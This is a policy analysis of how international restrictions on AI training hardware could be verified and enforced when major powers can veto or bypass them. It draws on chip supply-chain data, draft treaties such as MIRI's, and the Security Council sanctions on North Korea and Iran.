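# Enforcing International Restrictions on AI Training Hardware When Major States Can Block or Bypass Them

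## AI training hardware and what enforcing a restriction involves

An international restriction on AI training hardware would be an agreement between states to limit who may hold the specialised processors behind the most capable AI systems, or what the holders may do with them. No such agreement is in force, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the existing proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation. Current restrictions are national export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and several of its allies restrict sales of the machines that make them. This matters for enforcement because export controls bind the seller, so a target state that obtains the chips anyway violates no commitment of its own, though it may cause others to break American law.

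Proposals for an international agreement focus on hardware because it is much easier to control than training data, algorithms or finished models. A large training run needs a physical site with a heavy electricity supply, which outsiders can detect. Suppliers can withhold chips, and arithmetic operations can be counted. It is less clear whether states could enforce a limit on hardware, since some of the governments best placed to break it can also block a collective response or supply a friendly state that breaks it.

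### How AI chips are made, and by whom

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built to do a vast number of simple multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the work of training and running a large model. The best-known lines are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing capacity. Nvidia accounted for about half of those chips and more than 66% of their computing capacity.

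Nvidia designs its chips but relies on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to fabricate them. TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Fabrication means etching circuits into a silicon disc called a wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. The calculating part of the chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply almost all HBM.

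The last step is packaging. TSMC sets the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a process it calls CoWoS, because ordinary packaging cannot make the connections dense enough. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, memory then replaced it, and the memory shortage will likely last through 2027.

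Restricting some of these steps would target AI chips more selectively than restricting others. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply by value in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. The rest of the advanced logic went largely into phones, personal computers and networking equipment. A limit on HBM or CoWoS packaging would therefore fall almost entirely on AI, but enforcers of a limit on logic wafers would have to distinguish AI chips from phone chips made in the same factories.

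Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think it is technically feasible to track every new AI chip from the factory to its data centre, and to halt production if tracking fails, because so few firms are involved. Their assessment excludes legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which may well prevent tracking before any technical problem does. Still, the location of the dominant firms favours a restriction in one respect, since the United States is the only one of their host governments with a veto in the UN Security Council. Suppliers can also refuse to sell without the Council's approval.

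The Chinese company Huawei is a notable exception to this concentration. It developed a separate manufacturing chain for its Ascend chips after American controls cut it off from TSMC. Ascend chips made up about 6% of the AI chips counted in 2025.

### From compute thresholds to numbers of chips

Rules on AI training usually set a compute threshold, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), above which a training run needs supervision or is forbidden. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Draft international agreements would prohibit training above a threshold of 10^24, 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP, depending on the draft.

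Inspectors and customs officers count chips, so the threshold has to be converted into a number of chips. That number is the threshold divided by the operations one chip can perform in the time available, which is its peak speed times the share of that peak it achieves in practice times the number of seconds. NVIDIA lists its H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips part of the arithmetic. According to a footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet, the speed for ordinary work is half that, or close to 10^15 FLOP per second.

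Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so it is reasonable to assume they average 40% of their peak speed. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, so over 180 days (15.6 million seconds) it would perform 10^15 × 0.4 × 15.6 million, or about 6 × 10^21 FLOP.

| Threshold (FLOP) | H100s needed for 180 days | Electrical load | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | about 160 | 0.16 MW | $5 million |
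| 10^25 | about 1,600 | 1.6 MW | $54 million |
| 10^27 | about 160,000 | 160 MW | $5.4 billion |

The power load is based on Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of roughly 10 megawatts for 10,000 such chips. The price is based on the H100's release price of $34,000, which excludes servers and buildings.

Analysts convert chips of different makes into H100-equivalents so that they can add them up. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure is based on specifications, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy for real performance.

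By this measure, 160,000 chips is a very large installation, though no longer exceptional. The Colossus 1 data centre held the world record with about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since that site opened. A run of 10^27 FLOP would use about twice as much compute as the run that trained xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A mid-sized company could afford 160 chips. Enforcing a ban at 10^24 FLOP would require someone to account for batches of that size within a world stock of 20 million.

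The number of chips needed for a given amount of training compute is also less fixed than the table suggests. A state prepared to wait a year needs half as many chips. If it can train with 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 performs twice as fast, the number halves again, to about 40 chips for 10^24 FLOP. Developers have used both methods. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an estimate that using more chips accounted for only 40% of the growth in training compute, while longer runs accounted for about 33% and better chips for about 27%. A limit on chip numbers alone would still let a state increase its training compute through longer runs or better chips.

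### Verification, denial and punishment

Verification means finding out whether a state is following a rule. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) break the task into parts. The verifier has to confirm that declared models came from the declared code and data, and that they have the properties the rule demands. It must also account for all the work done in known data centres, and establish that there are no hidden ones. Failure in any part undermines the rest, so even a flawless audit of the declared sites is of little use if the forbidden training run takes place at an undeclared one.

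Enforcement makes a breach impossible or makes the violator lose more than it gains. Verification alone does neither. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their analysis ends when a violation is discovered and does not specify what response would deter one. Baker and colleagues outline escalating responses, from requests for clarification and focused investigations, through more intrusive inspection, to temporary shutdowns of computing clusters and partial penalties. Each response requires a body with the authority to order it and members willing to carry it out. Verification can still aid enforcement, because a state that refuses inspection can be presumed in breach, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and others can respond without first finding hidden chips.

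A restriction can be enforced by denial, which withholds the means of a breach, such as chips or the machines for making them, or by punishment, which leaves the means in place and penalizes the violator afterwards. Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, draw their examples from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which a violator may lose access to civilian nuclear technology, face diplomatic isolation and be referred to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Their equivalents for AI include trade restrictions, a form of punishment, and chips that switch themselves off after a set amount of calculation, a form of denial.

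Some measures both punish and deny. If suppliers stop selling chips to a state because it broke a limit, the embargo penalizes the state and also reduces what it can do next. The distinction still matters because punishment fails when nobody imposes it or the target can bear it, while denial fails when the goods get through.

### When the threat of punishment deters

A government that weighs costs and benefits will refrain from a breach if

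chance of detection × chance of response × cost imposed > gain from the breach.

The chance of response here means the chance that other states act once they have detected the breach. Suppose inspectors would detect a forbidden training run with probability 0.8, other states would respond with probability 0.9, and the violator would then lose 100 units of whatever it values. Its expected loss is 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72, so the threat deters a run worth 50. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how differently a major power's interference affects each term.

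| Case | Chance of response | Cost imposed | Expected cost (detection 0.8) | Expected cost (detection certain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 0.9 | 100 | 72 | 90 |
| Veto | 0.2 | 100 | 16 | 20 |
| Supply gap | 0.9 | 40 | 28.8 | 36 |
| Veto and supply gap | 0.2 | 40 | 6.4 | 8 |

A veto makes a response less likely, and a supply gap (any route by which the restricted state still gets computing capacity) reduces the cost that the response imposes. Either is enough to bring the expected cost below 50. The last column shows that even perfect inspection does not restore deterrence in any of the three cases with interference, so spending more on detection cannot make up for a blocked or evaded response. With the veto in place and detection at 0.8, the cost imposed would have to exceed 312 for the threat to deter again.

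The condition has the same core as the one in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which formally models a pause in frontier AI development between a leading country and a follower. The model gives each country a value of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other does not respond, and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 over compliance if it gets away with it, but ends up 2.2 lower than that if its rival detects the cheating in time and responds. Deterrence thus requires at least about a 32% chance of timely detection (0.7 divided by 2.2).

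That bar is surprisingly low, and it depends on Gan's assumption that the injured country responds by restarting its own AI programme, which it prefers to waiting and which no third party can veto. If the chance of response in the same example drops to 0.2, even certain detection yields only 0.44 against a gain of 0.7. Restarting is also a poor way to uphold the agreement, because it ends the restraint the agreement was meant to secure. Only a country with a programme worth restarting can respond this way.

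Two points are clear in Gan's model but not in the simple product. The first is that detection helps only if it leaves time to act, and that time shrinks as a pause goes on because computing capacity keeps growing. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to overtake the halted leader, but one that cheats a year later needs only 8.61 months. Inspectors who take ten months to find the programme would be in time in the first case but too late in the second. The second point is that deterrence is weaker than prevention. At the 32% threshold, a secret advance still has a 68% chance of success, so the agreement relies on governments deciding that the attempt is not worth it. Gan's payoffs are illustrative, as the paper says, and a government that expected decisive military advantage from a breach might value that gain far above anything the other side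 could take away.

The product also treats its terms as fixed, although ambiguous evidence of a breach will also make a response less likely, and a costly response may deter the states that have to carry it out. Most importantly, the product describes a violator's choice, and denial does not depend on that choice. A state that cannot get 160,000 chips cannot complete the 10^27 run in 180 days, even if it wants to and does not fear sanctions. Partial denial enters the calculation only indirectly, by making the breach slower or more expensive and so reducing the gain.

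### Three test states

How much these distinctions matter depends on who breaks the rule, and three imaginary violators cover most of the range.

The isolated state has no veto, no protector with a veto, and no advanced chip industry. An example would be a mid-sized country with cheap electricity and one national computing centre of 5,000 imported H100s. In 180 days these chips could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above a limit of 10^25 and far below one of 10^27. The undisturbed figure of 72 is most plausible here. Denial is also strong, because the country has to import every additional chip, but it takes time to work. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading AI chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, so the 5,000 chips would remain useful for some time after an embargo began.

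The protected state may own an identical computing centre, but it also has a patron among the five permanent members of the Security Council, each of which can veto a resolution. The patron can block sanctions (the veto row of the table) or let them pass and keep trading (the supply-gap row). It can also undermine denial by shipping chips or renting out capacity in its own data centres, as far as its own supply allows. A patron without a chip industry can give full diplomatic cover but can pass on only the hardware it obtains elsewhere.

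A self-supplying power holds a veto and makes its own AI chips. China is the closest current example, although it has much less capacity than the United States. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips, compared with 72% in the United States. It also reports that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the largest site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The United States fits the description less neatly because, although it has a veto, the leading chip designers and most of the installed chips, it still relies on factories in Taiwan for most new ones.

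If a state makes its own AI chips, other states have to restrict its access to the lithography machines and memory it needs, which can slow production but won't necessarily stop it. A state's ability to make chips also leaves any agreement it has joined vulnerable. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie and colleagues (2025) propose chips with built-in safeguards whose rules no single state could rewrite. They concede that a state able to manufacture chips could still gradually leave the agreement by going back to producing chips without the safeguards.

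## How proposed AI agreements would be enforced

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles in treaty language for a coalition led by the United States and China. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superhuman AI, drafted the articles as an illustration for negotiators to revise. Article II defines artificial superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

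Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would set policy, approve surprise inspections and judge violations. The Coalition Technical Body, under a Director-General whom the council appoints, would track chips and check how their owners use them. All "proactive" council decisions would need consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions.

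MIRI's draft contains two types of consensus rule. The first keeps an activity forbidden until both members consent, so either member can uphold the restriction by refusing. The second undermines enforcement when the members disagree, because any response to a breach has to wait until both consent and a single refusal protects the violator.

### Training and chip stocks

Article IV prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and further training of older models above 10^23 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must submit its code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing, on site, before it starts, so either side can block it. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a separate text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a more permissive default. It lets a developer go ahead if the international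 agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend that period.

Article II presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond the Article IV limits aims at superintelligence, because nobody could show in advance that a half-trained model would be able to destroy humanity. This would make a breach easier to prove than the definition of superintelligence suggests, since an accuser would have to show only that a training run took place and how large it was.

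Under Article V, which covers existing chips, each party must move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared and monitored facilities within 120 days. It must also file a register of those clusters and update it at least every 90 days. Transfers need 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, and broken chips count as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction.

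Scher and colleagues chose the figure of 16 because a cluster of that size, using 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed, would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. It would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week. The limit therefore makes a forbidden run on a single undeclared cluster very slow but not impossible.

Moving chips to declared sites is partly meant to make them easier for other parties to disable. But large data centres stay where they are, under their existing owners, so a founding power that expelled the inspectors would still have all its chips. Article V therefore gives other states a list of targets but leaves the chips under the violator's control. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and estimate that if states instead decommissioned existing chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people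 can continue using existing AI models.

Under Article VII, owners must power down any chips whose use the technical body cannot verify. Verification could include remote deactivation by the Executive Council. Consensus weakens both measures against a founder, because either founder could veto the technical body's assessment and the council could not use remote deactivation against a member that objected.

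### Chip production and non-parties

Article VI requires monitoring of new chips from fabrication to installation. Any plant that the technical body cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. The rules for sales then depend on what a party is selling and to whom:

- For AI chips sold to another party, the presumption is approval, and the technical body tracks the transfer.
- For chipmaking machines sold to another party, the Executive Council must agree by consensus.
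- For chips or machines sold to a non-party, the presumption is denial.

The agreement treats chipmaking machines more strictly than chips because chips last only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for much longer. Scher and colleagues are particularly worried about a country that joins, builds up a chip industry under the agreement's protection and then leaves. The consensus rule lets either founder prevent this by withholding consent. It would also let the United States keep blocking China's purchases of lithography machines even if China complied fully, which would make China less likely to accept the agreement.

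Non-parties would face a broader prohibition. Under Article I, only parties could own AI chips and manufacturing capacity that could lead to superintelligence, and this would bind even states that never signed. Parties would also need authorisation to sell non-parties other chips made on a 28-nanometre process or better, a category much wider than AI hardware. Non-parties could still rent AI chips located in member states, but the technical body would monitor those chips like any others. Scher and colleagues suggest banning such rental as a possible further step.

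Under these rules, the isolated state introduced earlier would lose access to new chips whether or not it consented, but it would keep the 5,000 H100s it had already imported. The coalition would have to persuade it to join, impose sanctions or act against the computing centre directly. Scher and colleagues expect few such holdouts, because they think a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other states.

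Taiwan's disputed status would complicate signing a treaty, and TSMC makes most of its AI chips there. The rules for non-parties, applied literally, would deny Taiwan's factories new machines. Scher and colleagues would avoid this by copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections in Taiwan, which is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

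### A breach by a founding power

Suppose that, some years into the agreement, the United States runs 20,000 undeclared H100-equivalents at a military site. If each averages 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the speed assumed earlier for an H100, together they pass the limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 35 hours.

**Detection.** China could find the site without anyone's permission. Article X provides for separate American and Chinese verification efforts that draw on each country's intelligence services, and the technical body must share everything it learns with both. Parties also promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote sensing, and to offer asylum to whistleblowers. The United States could still hide the site, but it could not veto China's search. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, so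 a site twice that size is at some risk of discovery.

China sends the United States a complaint under Article XI, which gives the United States 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. Nobody can block this step either. The United States replies that the site runs ordinary military software. By the fifth day, the run has reached about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

China asks for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. It could have asked on the first day, since Article X does not require it to wait for an explanation. The Executive Council must approve any such request by consensus, so the United States, one of its two members, can end the collective process by refusing.

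If the inspected state agreed, it would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but both it and the requesting party must approve the team. By the sixth day the training run would have used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly what Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. The timetable would work better for a smaller violation, since a run on 1,000 chips would take 29 days to reach the limit, but it is unclear whether anyone would find a site that small.

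The inspection rule in MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, also departs from its model, the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the convention, a requested challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. The draft also provides for short-notice inspections, but it omits this voting rule and reverses the default, which makes inspections easier to block.

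Without an inspection, China could still use its own intelligence to ask the council to find a violation. If the council found one, it could demand extra monitoring, require the United States to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. Neither Article III, which sets the voting rules, nor Article XI excludes an accused member from the decision.

It is safer to assume that the United States could block the finding and, with it, every collective penalty. Article III requires consensus for "proactive" decisions and provides no other voting rule, and MIRI's *Summary* describes the council as governing by unanimous consensus. Because the article does not define "proactive", a lawyer could argue that judging a complaint is reactive and does not require consensus. China could appeal to the UN Security Council, but the United States has a veto there too.

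Article XII of the draft lets any party with "credible evidence" of a breach take "Protective Actions" without a prior council vote. Except in emergencies, the party must first try measures such as trade or asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It may then sabotage the project through cyber operations, seize chips or attack the site. The other parties promise not to retaliate for a measured action or treat it as a provocation.

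The council reviews actions under Article XII only after they are taken, and China could veto a finding that it had gone too far. The article gives each founder a lawful response that its rival cannot block, but it also lets each founder judge its own evidence. A founder that struck a weather-forecasting centre by honest mistake would face no more legal restraint than one whose strike was justified.

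The draft thus ends up relying on the mechanism in Gan's model, in which the injured country responds on its own. The chance of a response is then the chance that China would risk confronting a nuclear-armed state over a data centre, and a treaty clause probably doesn't raise it much.

If China were the violator instead, the United States could also refuse consent to every later sale of chipmaking machines, and no vote could overrule it. China has no comparable power over the United States, whose companies design most of the world's AI chips. The draft's denial measures therefore work better against China than against the United States, even though the two countries have equal votes.

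A founding state could withdraw from the agreement instead of cheating. Article XV requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. A state that complied would be harmless afterwards, but one leaving to build superintelligence would seem to have little reason to comply. Only the Protective Actions of Article XII could be used to enforce the obligation against a founding power. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite UN sanctions.

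### Other violators and other voting rules

The same rules work better against a violator that neither founder wants to protect. If the isolated state joined and then cheated, the United States and China could order an inspection, find a violation and call for sanctions without consulting anyone else. The result for a protected state depends on its patron. Russia, Britain and France can veto Security Council resolutions but would initially have no seat on the Executive Council, so Russia could not formally block action there against a state it protects, as the United States or China could. Scher and colleagues expect the Executive Council to admit other powerful states over time, and under a consensus rule each new member would add another veto.

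The book's website draft gives no state a veto over inspections. Its Executive Council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten for elected members, and approves inspections by majority. In the example above, the United States would have one vote. To stop the inspection, it would need enough allies to defeat the motion, or five other members to stay away with it, since the council needs ten members present. However, like MIRI's draft, this one gives the inspected state a say over the choice of inspectors, which leaves that state some power to obstruct.

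Majority voting may drive away the members the treaty most needs. The commentary on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website acknowledges that governments may be unwilling to give an international body this much authority, and suggests a narrower arrangement between the United States and China. Scher and colleagues built their draft around those two powers because no agreement would be viable without both. Both would probably require a veto, among other terms, before signing.

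Barring the accused state from voting would not solve the problem in a council of two. If the United States had to step aside, China alone would decide whether the United States was guilty, which is hardly different from the unilateral judgement that Article XII already allows. Recusal helps only if the council has enough other members to decide the case and they are willing to vote against a superpower.

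### Proposals with a more automatic response

Other proposals rely less on a joint vote after a breach. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies. A state would be certified if it regulated its own AI industry to an international standard. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to sell AI hardware to those jurisdictions. One model is the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

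In this scheme each government enforces the standard through its own trade law, so there is no single vote for a major power to veto. States might also have to apply the trade bans to be certified themselves. A state that kept supplying an uncertified partner would then risk losing its own access to certified markets, which would give it a reason to stop.

The scheme looks much weaker against a large economy. As AI spreads through manufacturing and services, a ban on goods made with AI would come close to a ban on all trade, and few governments would impose that on the United States or China. The organisation would more likely certify a major power that doesn't deserve certification. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so it wouldn't restrict a military training programme.

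Belfield (2025) proposes a narrower penalty in *Domestic Frontier AI Regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI*. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of the most advanced AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, states without certified regulation could not import advanced chips. This penalty would cost the enforcing states less than a general trade ban, since they would give up only chip sales. It would put strong pressure on countries that import all their chips, but much less on a power that makes its own.

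The "Pause Button" proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues relies on the self-stopping chips mentioned earlier, which stop without a council first having to find a violation. But someone still has to set the limit and issue new licences, and a power that makes its own chips could build them without the limit.

| Proposal | Threshold | Who decides | Voting rule | Penalty | Non-parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
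| MIRI draft | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | Executive Council of the US and China | Consensus; unilateral action also allowed | Loss of hardware, sanctions, sabotage or force | No chips or chipmaking machines |
| Book's website draft | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | 15-member Executive Council | Majority | Protective Actions, which may include destroying chips | No unsupervised AI chips |
| Secure Chips Agreement | National rules based on compute | Agency that certifies national rules | Penalty follows from certification | No imports of advanced chips | Same as uncertified states |
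| Pause Button | Cap on a chip's total calculation | Licensing authorities | No vote needed for automatic shut-off | Chip shut-off, trade restrictions | Export controls |
| Jurisdictional certification | International oversight standards | Certifying organisation, then each trading state | Each state applies its own trade law | Loss of trade in goods made with AI, and possibly of AI hardware | Same as uncertified states |

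None of the five proposals can, through its ordinary procedures, force a major state that can supply itself to comply. Under the certification schemes and the Pause Button, no state can veto punishment, but the penalties work only if the violator needs something from abroad. MIRI's draft includes a penalty that could hurt a state that supplies itself, but only if a rival government is willing to impose it.

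### Objections from China's standpoint

An agreement could also fail inside a country whose leaders intended to keep it. *A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, combines a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI with licensing by national regulators independent of political decisions. A deliberate search for ways the plan could fail found several weaknesses in applying it to China.

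Proposals that assume independent regulators fit China poorly, because its regulators work within a system led by the Communist Party. A ministry that supported a leading AI company could press them to overlook a breach. A treaty might do better to require competence and outside verification rather than independence. There is a precedent in China's civil nuclear industry, where IAEA inspectors work alongside national agencies that are not politically independent.

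Local governments could be another obstacle, because officials benefit from growth and investment and may protect companies that provide them. During China's air pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, authorities in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry. Enforcement improved once the central government sent its own inspection teams. Data centres also bring provinces investment and prestige, so a treaty that relied on local reporting could face similar under-reporting.

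Companies might also evade the rules, such as by training several models below the threshold on grey-market chips and then merging them. The national government's interests could change too. A country that imports its best chips has a strong reason to comply, but that reason weakens as its domestic industry improves. The United States is already largely in this position, with less reason to comply, so the problem is not limited to China.

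The design of MIRI's draft answers some of these objections. Article IX requires each party to have a domestic agency that can penalise forbidden research, but the agency need not be independent, because foreign inspectors and intelligence services check the result. American and Chinese inspectors would both be present before any monitored training run began, which would make it harder for a province to shield a favoured company. The central government could also consent to a challenge inspection to expose a local violation. But because it could refuse an inspection to hide one, the draft would work much better against violations by disobedient officials than against violations by the government itself.

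Scher and colleagues reject voluntary declarations of chips because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding some. They accept that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, but believe both would act if their leaders understood the danger, since superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

That argument explains why a government might sign, but it explains less well why the government would keep complying for decades. Two governments that both remained convinced of the danger would rarely need to punish each other. The difficult case is a government that signs in alarm and later decides that the danger was exaggerated, or that its own scientists have solved it. By then it may also have a stronger chip industry. The draft's limits on chipmaking machines would slow that industry's progress but do nothing to keep the government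 worried about the technology.

### What governments have agreed to so far

Existing commitments are much weaker than any of these proposals. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate on the risks. The declaration set no limit on chips or training. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but this commitment does not limit computing capacity.

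The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026. It gives them a forum for discussing restrictions, but it sets no rules for either country and no procedure for responding to violations.

MIRI suggests a sequence in which such contacts come early. In the first stage, the two countries would promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips within their own borders. In the second, they would set up secure channels between senior AI and cybersecurity officials, disclose information about their most important systems and notify each other before major training runs. In the third, they would negotiate verifiable limits and test ways of checking them. The September dialogue could lead to the second-stage channels, but the questions of who judges a founding power, and by what vote, would not arise until the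 third stage.

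## Vetoes in the Security Council: the North Korean and Iranian cases

Several proposals for restricting AI hardware would refer violations to the UN Security Council. The Council can order every UN member to stop selling certain goods to a violator, which no coalition of suppliers can do, but any of its five permanent members can veto the order. Russia and China voted for the Council's main sanctions on the North Korean and Iranian nuclear programs and later obstructed their enforcement, so the two cases can show how much of a restriction survives when major powers that once supported it turn against it.

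### How the Council imposes sanctions

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Council first determines that a situation threatens international peace. Article 41 then allows it to order measures short of force, such as arms embargoes, asset freezes and bans on particular goods. All UN members agree under Article 25 to carry out its decisions, including members that opposed the measure or have never sat on the Council.

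The Council has no customs officers or police, so each government must apply the sanctions through its own laws. The Council usually sets up a committee of all 15 members, which keeps the list of sanctioned people and companies and decides on exemptions. It often adds a panel of experts, a small group of independent investigators who report breaches. These committees work by consensus, so any member, permanent or elected, can block a decision.

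Article 27 sets the Council's voting rules. Procedural decisions, such as whether to hold a meeting, need nine of the 15 votes, and no member can veto them. All other decisions need nine votes and the agreement of the five permanent members: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. By long practice, a permanent member vetoes a resolution only by voting against it, not by abstaining.

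A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully under Chapter VI of the Charter, but not when it votes on sanctions under Chapter VII. A permanent member can therefore veto sanctions against itself or a partner. All five permanent members would have to agree to give up this power, because Article 108 requires each of them to ratify any amendment to the Charter.

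### Four things a veto can stop

A permanent member can use its veto, or its place on a committee that works by consensus, to stop:

- the obligation, by vetoing a resolution that would impose sanctions or renew expiring ones
- the finding of a breach, by vetoing a resolution that declares a state in violation
- the monitoring, by vetoing the mandate of a panel of experts
- the appointment of staff, by rejecting the people who would chair a committee or sit on a panel

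A veto blocks a new decision, so what happens next depends on the terms of earlier resolutions. Russia vetoed the renewal of UN sanctions on Mali in August 2023 and the renewal of the panel of experts on North Korea in March 2024. Both times, 13 members voted in favour and China abstained. The Mali sanctions lapsed because they had an end date, but the North Korean sanctions have none and stayed in force when the panel ended. To lift them, Russia would need a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto.

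Russia and China also cannot veto discussion of a breach. They objected to Council meetings on Iran's nuclear programme in March, June and October 2026, and lost each time by 11 votes to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. UN coverage reports the March and June votes, and Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reports the October vote.

### North Korea after the UN panel

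The Council has sanctioned North Korea over its nuclear programme since 2006, and in 2009 it added a panel of experts whose mandate needed renewal about once a year. Russia had a direct interest in ending that mandate. Kenyon (2026), in *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*, notes that the panel's last report documented several Russian violations. The National reports that Britain also accuses Russia of receiving North Korean ballistic missiles for its war in Ukraine.

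Russia argued that the sanctions no longer reflected reality and that the panel relied on biased Western information. It wanted the sanctions themselves to require annual renewal, which would have let Russia end them by vetoing a renewal, as it had done with the sanctions on Mali.

In October 2024 eleven states set up a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). They are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Britain and the United States. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (16 September 2026) covers North Koreans who work abroad to earn money for their government. In 2017 the Council banned UN members from letting North Koreans earn income on their territory and gave them until 2019 to send existing workers home.

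| MSMT estimate | Range |
|---|---|
| Workers abroad, in at least 17 countries | 35,600 to 101,280 |
| Workers in China | 20,000 to 70,000 |
| Workers in Russia at the end of 2025 | 15,000 to 30,000 |
| Earnings for the North Korean government in 2025 | $450 million to $800 million |

China and Russia, which both voted for the 2017 ban, account for about 98% of the North Korean workers by both the low and high estimates. From 2023 to 2025, 10,000 to 20,000 workers went home from China, but about 10,000 new ones arrived between January 2025 and January 2026. According to MSMT, the Russian government uses student visas to disguise workers, some of whom build military drones at a factory in Tatarstan.

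These figures are rough. The highest estimate of the workforce is almost three times the lowest, and it is hard to see how the workers could earn as much as $800 million. MSMT puts the average wage in Russia at $7,500 a year, and monthly wages there may be up to five times those in China. Even if all 101,280 workers earned the Russian average, they would earn only about $760 million in total, and the government takes 80–90% of their wages. North Korean IT workers, who can earn up to $10,000 a month, may make up the difference.

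Many host countries ignored the 2019 deadline while the UN panel was still working, so the panel's later loss does not explain the breach either. The panel could report that China and Russia were breaking the rule but could not make them stop.

### What a monitoring team can do without UN status

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) can investigate and publish without Russia's permission, because Russia has no say over its mandate or staff. Its members combine their own governments' information with public sources. Before publishing the labour report, the team notified 35 countries and included the replies that contained substantial new information. It also offers to publicise the efforts of governments that investigate the workers or send them home.

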